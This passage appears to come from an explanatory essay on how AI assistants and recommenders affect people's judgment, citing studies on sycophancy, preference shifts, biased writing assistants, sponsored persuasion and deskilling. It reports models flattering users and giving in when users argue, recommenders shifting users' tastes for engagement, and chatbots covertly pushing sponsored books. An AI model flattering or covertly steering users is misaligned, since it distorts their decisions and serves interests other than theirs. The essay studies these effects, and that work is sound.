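Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations in which users had rated replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions all had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

One explanation for the ratings is that people like an adviser who settles things for them, even when this does them no good. Another is that many of these conversations were helpful. A conversation with the potential for harm does not necessarily cause any, and a person with a painful problem may be especially grateful for a clear answer. The ratings fit both explanations. They also come only from users who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

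Users gave a thumbs up less often than average when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. This is partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it gave a thumbs up more often than average, so a company can't count on bad ratings to reveal this kind of harm.

Developers train their models on people's preferences, often using a preference model, which learns to score replies as people would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment and had it produce 32 replies to each. When they chose the replies that a standard preference model scored highest, the share that took over the user's judgment changed little. Training this way would not necessarily make the problem worse, but it would do little to fix it.

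In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at their release. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

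The change may come from a shift in who rates conversations and why. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about basic mistakes and 30 conversations with potential for distortion, or 3%. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 30 conversations make up 3.75% of the remaining 800. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much each factor contributed.

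### Flattering advice in personal conflicts

Unlike chat records, an experiment can show whether the AI caused a change in someone's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from several companies endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

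Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this affects the person receiving the advice. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows how the flattered and criticised groups differed.

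| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, in which people presumably had firmer views. In the live chat, ratings on the seven-point scales differed by about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

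Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced their judgment about as much as one labelled as human. They also rated flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The researchers controlled the advice, and people still preferred the kind that made them less willing to apologise, which supports the less comfortable explanation of Claude's approval ratings.

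The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong might have been right not to apologise, and criticism could have misled them.

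The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Ruth's assistant did not praise her, but it too left out Tom's side.

Newer models seem to flatter less. In Anthropic's spring 2026 sample, a model acting as judge identified flattery in 9% of conversations where users sought personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Claude gave in more often when users argued with it, and they argued most about relationships. Anthropic used such cases to train Claude Opus 4.7, then had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. On relationships, Opus 4.7 flattered about half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

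Making AI advisers less flattering would not stop users from handing over their judgment. Users can still ask an honest adviser to write their break-up message, or accept its blunt opinion of a partner instead of forming their own.

### Who people would have asked instead

Whether AI advice helps depends partly on what it replaces. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. Others told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For someone with a question about immigration papers or a medicine, a chatbot that explains the options and recommends seeing an expert may be much better than no advice.

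Users think they benefit. Nearly all Americans who ask chatbots about health find the information helpful (Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). In a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, October 2026).

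They may be right. A chatbot is patient and available at any hour, and it can draw on more information about visa rules than most people's friends can. But the flattery experiments show that people can rate advice more highly when it makes them less fair to someone else, so their satisfaction isn't enough to show that they are right. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel may give more useful advice, even if it is less comforting.

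None of these studies compared the decisions people made after AI advice with the ones they would have made after talking to a friend or thinking alone.

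## How repeated recommendations change what people choose and want

When Ruth pressed Send, the assistant added her refusal to its record of her. The next time a friend invites her out on a Friday, it will rate another refusal as slightly more likely and will be quicker to suggest refusing. Each suggestion affects only a single evening, but the effects of repeated suggestions can accumulate.

A system recommends something, the user chooses, and that choice becomes data for the next recommendation, which covers a narrower range. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Online shops, streaming services and social media feeds have worked this way for years. Most of the research is about their recommender systems, the software that predicts what each person will like and shows them that first.

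A personal assistant can add a user's choices to their profile, and its maker can also use those choices to train later models. Meta lets Muse users opt out of this training, so it presumably uses their interactions unless they opt out.

### How a slight lean can grow

Suppose Ruth likes quiet evenings and suppers with friends equally. Of her last 20 invitations, she happened to decline 11. Her assistant suggests whichever answer she has given more often, so it now drafts a refusal every time. For every 20 invitations, Ruth sends 12 of the drafts without thinking and decides the other 8 herself, declining half of them, so she declines 16 in total.

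| Invitations so far | Declined so far | Share declined |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 40 | 27 | 68% |
| 60 | 43 | 72% |
| 80 | 59 | 74% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% |

The share rises gradually towards 80%. Which reply the assistant learned to draft was a matter of chance. If Ruth had accepted 11 of the first 20 invitations, the same assistant would have drafted acceptances, and its records would now show her accepting most invitations.

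Ruth's tendency to decline grows only if the assistant always recommends her more common answer. If it suggested declining 55% of the time, as often as she had declined before, she would decline about 53% of the next batch, and the tendency would fade.

In this example, the assistant has changed what Ruth sees, because every invitation now comes with a drafted refusal. It has also changed what she chooses, but not what she wants. When she stops to think, she still declines half the time, and she would immediately return to that rate if the drafts stopped.

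Her wants could change too. Suppose that after every 20 invitations, her own inclination moves a tenth of the way towards how she has just been replying. After 200 more invitations, she would decline about 73% of those she thought about, and would keep doing so for a while if the drafts stopped. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. A log of her replies would look much the same whether or not her wants had changed.

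Evidence that recommender systems change what people see is strong. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based feed contained more partisan posts, by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier ones, by 0.47. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

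*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement led people to choose more extreme material.

A biased system can also revive a bias that people had lost. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They began with a slight bias, which disappeared with practice. They then judged more sets, saw a biased AI system's answers, and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and their bias grew again. But these were judgments about faces, and a change in what someone wants is harder to detect.

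### Ratings that pull people's own ratings

In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues published the best-known experiments on how recommendations affect liking, in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* They found that a predicted rating acts as an anchor, pulling later judgments towards it. The details below come from an earlier version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, which Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues presented at a 2011 workshop.

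In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had made it up, and it was either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high prediction before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low one rated it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

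Some participants saw the prediction only after the episode, just before rating it, and it had about the same effect. This suggests that the prediction affected people's ratings more than it affected their enjoyment of the programme. When the researchers said the system was at an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

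In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing a real recommender system's predicted ratings, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. For every point the researchers added or subtracted, people's own ratings moved about 0.35 points in the same direction.

This makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. If it predicts a rating one point too high, the user's rating rises by about 0.35, so the error appears to be only 0.65. The system then uses the inflated rating to make its next prediction. An assistant that judges its suggestions by how satisfied users say they are could have the same problem. For example, Ruth might rate an evening at home more highly because her phone had told her she needed one.

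These experiments measured what people said within minutes of watching or reading something, so they don't show that anyone went on to want more comedies of that kind. Still, the same episode was rated 2.78 or 3.48 depending on an arbitrary number, which casts doubt on the idea that people have fixed preferences that a system merely detects.

### Estimating what a person would otherwise have wanted

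People's tastes change all the time without software, so to show that a system caused a change, a researcher has to estimate what the person would have come to want without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to make this estimate before a company releases a new recommender.

Their method represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The person's value for the item is u · x, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the two numbers in each list stood for comedy and suspense, for example, someone with preferences (3, 1) would value a programme rated (2, 1) at 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

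Nobody can observe a person's preferences (u) directly, so the researchers train a model on records of what people saw and what they picked. The model estimates a person's current preferences from their history and uses that estimate to predict their next choice. The researchers then compare the prediction with the actual choice to judge the estimate. To do this, they have to assume something about how preferences lead to choices, such as that people usually, but not always, pick what they value most.

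The researchers then use the model as a stand-in for the person. The new recommender offers it some items, it picks one, its estimated preferences change, and the process repeats. They run the same simulation under a baseline that represents life without the new system, and compare the two:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the person chooses at step t with the new recommender, uₜ is what they want by then, and bₜ is what they would have wanted under the baseline. E is the average over many simulated runs, and Σ adds up the steps. D therefore measures how much better the chosen items match the preferences the new recommender has helped shape than the preferences the person would have had under the baseline.

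Suppose that after a year of quiet Fridays, Ruth has come to value each one at 8 out of 10, but would have valued it at 5 without the assistant. Each quiet Friday then adds 3 to D, so ten of them add 30. If she would have come to value them at 8 without the assistant, D is zero, no matter how many suppers she has missed.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they could know the true preferences only in a simulation. They compared a short-sighted recommender, designed to please users at each step, with a long-term one, designed to maximise engagement over the whole period. They then trained a third system to maximise engagement while also choosing items that would have suited the users' original and baseline preferences. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were by each standard.

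| Recommender | By the preferences users ended up with | By their original preferences | By their baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looked best when judged only by how well it satisfied users' preferences at the time. It did this by shifting users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Without that shift, they would have disliked what it recommended. The third system avoided most of this but got about 30% less engagement.

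The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences. The results show that the method can detect the problem when it exists, but not how often it occurs in real life.

### Why the baseline is hard to choose

The simplest baseline for judging changes in preference is what the person wanted at the start, but it treats every change as suspect, including a new love of jazz or a growing distaste for cigarettes. A system designed to minimise such changes would act to keep Ruth's preferences as they were in September.

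Carroll and colleagues would like to know how preferences would develop if people could see everything available and fully control how their preferences changed. Since nobody is in that position, they instead use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They treat these shifts as reasonably safe, but don't claim that every other change is bad.

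Random suggestions are an odd stand-in for natural preference change, though, because a random recommender also influences people. In the simulation, preferences drifted under it too. For Tom's invitation, the equivalent would be an assistant that chose at random whether to draft an acceptance or a refusal. Without an assistant, Ruth would still have had her sister's opinions, her old habits and perhaps a magazine article about burnout. None of these is random, and some might have influenced her more than the assistant did.

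A company could use people without an assistant as the baseline instead. It would have to assign the assistant at random, because people who choose to get one may already differ from those who don't. Even then, the comparison would become less clear as assistants spread. If most of Ruth's friends let an assistant answer their invitations, her social life would change even if she didn't have one.

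Comparing a user's preferences with a baseline can't establish whether a change was good. Someone who wanted to exercise more, and whose assistant helped them learn to enjoy it, has changed a lot and is probably glad. The measure would flag that case along with Ruth's quiet Fridays. A company can use it to find changes worth examining, but somebody still has to judge whether the user would endorse them.

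### What experiments on social media feeds found

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in which some users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, including more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes had not changed significantly. If recommendation loops strongly changed what people want or believe, one might expect switching them off to have had a visible effect on those attitudes.

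Experiments on Meta's platforms that reduced reshared posts, like-minded sources or political advertisements also found no effect on polarisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested slanted and balanced video recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage, and found that the slanted ones did little to polarise viewers. These results are good evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly change someone's politics.

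However, turning off a loop that has run for years is different from never having started it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they had. The main results cover 4,965 people.

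People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other side did not change.

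Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The group that had it switched off was about three times as large, so a similar effect would have been easier to detect.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. People keep following accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so they keep seeing the posts. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could examine, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people assigned to stay on the chronological feed.

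Another possible explanation is that the people who switched on the algorithmic feed were unusual in ways that made them react differently. They had previously chosen the chronological feed, which only 24% of participants used. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out this explanation.

Feeds can also shift attitudes in a direction researchers choose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankings promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect is small, but American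 polarisation has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

The effects of feeds on attitudes range from undetectable to modest, and they seem larger for views on current events than for party loyalty. An everyday preference, such as one for quiet Fridays, is probably easier to change than party loyalty because people think about it less and it matters less to their identity. If so, assistants might affect everyday judgment more than feeds affect politics, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on assistants.

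In the X study, switching off the algorithm did not make people unfollow the activists. An assistant's effects might last in a similar way. After Ruth has declined four or five times, Tom may stop inviting her, and switching off the assistant would not bring the invitations back.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Unlike a feed, which gives people things to read, Ruth's assistant gave her words to send as her own. Several experiments have tested whether writing with a biased assistant changes what people think.

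In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

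People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in any given sentence. Accepting its suggestions wholesale doesn't fully explain this, since they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Hurried writers shifted most toward the assistant's side, but even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences argued it noticeably more often.

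Their opinions moved too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. Few people noticed the bias, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers could not measure how far any one person's opinion had moved, because they asked about earlier opinions only at the end.

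*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, addressed this problem in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The views of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, while the views of those who wrote without it did not.

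In the first experiment, about standardised tests in schools, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people without it. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so something about writing with the assistant made its arguments more influential. This may be because people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. After sending several warm refusals, Ruth might conclude that she likes to stay in. But opinions also shifted among the 30% or so of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily.

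Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. But a warning did help in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Those who had first read that its training data favoured sources on the other side of politics were less easily persuaded.

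The type of warning may explain this, since people guard against political opponents more readily than against a "biased" tool. The setting may also matter. People can recognize a chatbot's argument as an attempt to persuade them, and they can argue back. They can more easily mistake a suggestion for their own thought when it appears at the end of a sentence they are still writing.

These experiments tested strong, one-sided bias on public issues, and only over a short period. If an ordinary assistant favored quiet evenings, that bias would come from its training or a guess about the user rather than an instruction, and would probably be weaker and less consistent. But its user might see the suggestions every day.

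### How long persuasion lasts

The effects of a single conversation with an AI can fade quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first but by only 1.9 points at follow-up. Human persuaders moved attitudes by 7.3 points at first and had no detectable effect at follow-up. In another experiment, an AI collected more real donations to charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

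This is reassuring about one-off advice but is weak evidence about continual advice. An assistant used daily can influence someone again before the effect of its last suggestion has worn off. The small remaining effects might then build up, or people might get bored with the suggestions and ignore them.

### Whether knowing the person adds force

A personal assistant knows far more about its user than any of these systems did, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it more persuasive.

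*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence on whether personalised messages are more persuasive. Some studies found that messages matched to people's personalities or values worked better than generic ones, and that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it was given basic facts about its opponents. Other large studies found that a well-written general argument did almost as well as a tailored one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study with 77,000 participants in which personalisation did not help.

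One reason may be that researchers often tailored messages to facts, such as age or sex, that may have nothing to do with why someone holds an opinion. Telling Ruth that women of 38 enjoy quiet evenings would probably not persuade her, but mentioning that she has had three late meetings might, because it bears on her decision. In the AI Security Institute's trial, where the advice concerned people's own problems, access to personal details raised the share who followed it by about four percentage points.

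Personalized appeals can backfire when they don't fit the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals matched to the reader, appeals matched to a different sort of person, and generic appeals. The matched appeals raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other, and the mismatched appeals did worst in both.

This gives users some protection against a false profile if they can tell the message doesn't fit. A parent will notice an appeal addressed to a childless student, but Ruth may not notice that "after a heavy week" rests on a wrong guess, because most people can find something heavy in their week if somebody mentions it.

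An assistant also has advantages that these studies did not test. It can choose when to make a recommendation, leave out alternatives and make one option easier to carry out than the others. Even if knowing Ruth's traits did not make its arguments more persuasive, the assistant could still use her calendar to work out when she was least likely to object.

### Whose interests a suggestion serves

The biases discussed so far come from chance or error, but an assistant can also be biased for commercial reasons. A company that earns money when its users buy one product rather than another has a reason to steer them towards that product, and they have little chance of noticing.

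Meta says that Muse does not share users' conversations, or the data on the cloud computer where it runs, with the company's advertising systems. If Ruth tells Muse that she sleeps badly, that should not lead to mattress advertisements on her Instagram. This is a significant limit on how Meta can use this information, because most of its business is advertising.

But the promise covers only data leaving Muse for the advertising systems, not what Muse recommends, and Meta plans to take a percentage of what people buy through it. With a commission of 5%, for example, Meta would earn $10 from a $200 hotel room and $15 from a $300 room. It would earn nothing from supper at Tom's, but might earn a little from a takeaway ordered for a quiet night in. There is no evidence that Muse favours suggestions that earn Meta more. Users would find this hard to check, because Muse's record of its actions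 shows what it did and plans to do, and a biased choice of hotel looks like any other booking.

Commissions also differ from paid placement. A company that takes a flat commission earns money from any purchase, and more from expensive ones, whereas with paid placement it earns money from particular sellers who pay to have their products shown prominently. A subscription, such as the one Dots require, avoids both incentives, but a company that relies on subscriptions still benefits when people feel they cannot manage without the product.

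*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how much a sponsor could gain. Participants shopped for a book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
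|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored placement | About 22% |
| Chatbot with sponsored placement | About 27% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Placement alone had very little effect on which books people chose, even in a chat. Instructing the chatbot to sell sponsored books had a large effect. A label and a warning, the usual remedies for hidden advertising, reduced this effect by less than six percentage points. When the chatbot had to disguise its purpose, people chose sponsored books less often, but still about twice as often as chance would predict.

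The stakes were low, since one book may be nearly as enjoyable as another. Participants might be more careful with a holiday budget or a pension. They might also trust an assistant that had worked well for them for a year more than this unfamiliar chatbot.

Companies may have a reason not to disclose such promotion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often missed personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed them, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. Labelling the advertisements may therefore lose the company some goodwill without protecting the buyer much, which is one reason laws on manipulation and duties of loyalty are now part of the debate.

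The pressure can also come from outside the company that makes the assistant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that outside service providers can sway what a proactive agent proposes to its user, although all the users in their tests were simulated.

Sponsorship can also affect later recommendations. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot stored each purchase as a sign of the buyer's taste. About 39 more shoppers in every 100 would have a sponsored book in their profile than if they had used the search page. The chatbot would then base future recommendations partly on that book, even if no sponsor paid for them.

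## Whether judgment weakens without practice, and when that matters

An assistant that answers Ruth's invitations for two years might make her worse at deciding without it, even if her tastes stay the same. This would be deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which is easy to confuse with simply putting in less effort. On Thursday Ruth gave the reply little thought because a draft was already there. If her phone broke the next week and she handled the next invitation as well as ever, she would have saved some effort without losing the skill. She has lost it only if she does worse without the assistant than she used to, and keeps doing worse after she has had time to readjust.

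Some people may never gain the skill. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human ability, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling", a term from work on medical training. Someone who gets an assistant at 18 won't have Ruth's twenty years of practice at answering invitations.

### Less effort while the help is there

Much of the evidence on effort is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. Participants reported whether they had thought critically about each task, and whether activities such as breaking down a problem took more or less effort than without AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their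 own ability reported more. Participants tended to find that thinking took less effort with AI, although some of the effort moved to checking its output and adapting it to the task.

The survey measured reported effort and did not test anyone's ability, with or without AI. A person who says analysis has become easier may have stopped doing it properly or may have a better tool.

### Learning with an assistant at hand

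Experiments can go further by testing people after taking the AI away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known one. It took place in 2023 at a large Turkish high school, where nearly 1,000 pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT-4, some with a version of it that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

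KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on a test that everyone took unaided. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. A newer, better model than GPT-4 would not necessarily do less harm, since it would give pupils more right answers to copy. The pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 learned less mathematics than their classmates, but didn't lose any they already knew.

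Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library (ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the half with the assistant averaged 50% and the other half 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

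Scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven people who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have done well anyway.

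*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for about ten minutes, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The software then removed the AI without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. The table shows the results for those three questions.

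| Experiment | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second version is the fairer test for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold without knowing any arithmetic. The second version replaced this rule with a short test given before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

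These people may have become less willing to do the work rather than less able. Pay did not depend on right answers and there was no penalty for skipping, so someone who had just watched a machine do fractions instantly may have seen little point in doing three more by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. A loss of willingness could still matter to Ruth, because someone who can weigh an invitation but no longer bothers will make much the same choices as someone who can't. But willingness may return within the hour, and the experiments ended too soon to show whether it did.

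In the second version, 61% of those with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had it. The groups probably differed in some way that the short test beforehand missed, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. All the groups had done about equally well on that test, but people who had the AI and ignored it later solved 89%, and ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles that has the same limit, reports that people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone, and links the weaker learning to help that displaced their own reasoning.

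Other students learned more when they could use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later. They also wrote better unaided essays a week later. Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The few who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day but had no such advantage a week later.

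One difference from Ruth's situation is that both groups in this experiment spent about the same time studying. Students with AI wrote less and read more, so they spent the time they saved on the same subject. When Ruth saves a minute on Tom's invitation, nothing prompts her to spend it considering whether she wants to see him.

### Losing a skill that people already have

Adults who hand over decisions they have made for years are more like experienced doctors than like pupils. The study that did most to raise concern about deskilling, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, followed experienced endoscopists in Poland. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, they found at least one adenoma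 in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the system.

A fall of six points is serious, because missed adenomas can become cancers. The number of examinations alone gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The study was also observational rather than randomized, so patients, workload or something else may have changed at the same time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal to investigate, not as a demonstration of deskilling.

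A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

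| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing may explain why this conflicts with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for some examinations when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If using the AI makes doctors less watchful when they next work without it, the effect might wear off once they stop using it altogether, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. People who use a personal AI assistant are in the Polish doctors' position, since they have it most days and only occasionally go without it.

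The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who don't rely on a tool wouldn't be expected to lose skill by using it. Their results are also too imprecise to exclude a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

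Two other studies of endoscopists also show no loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady for three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

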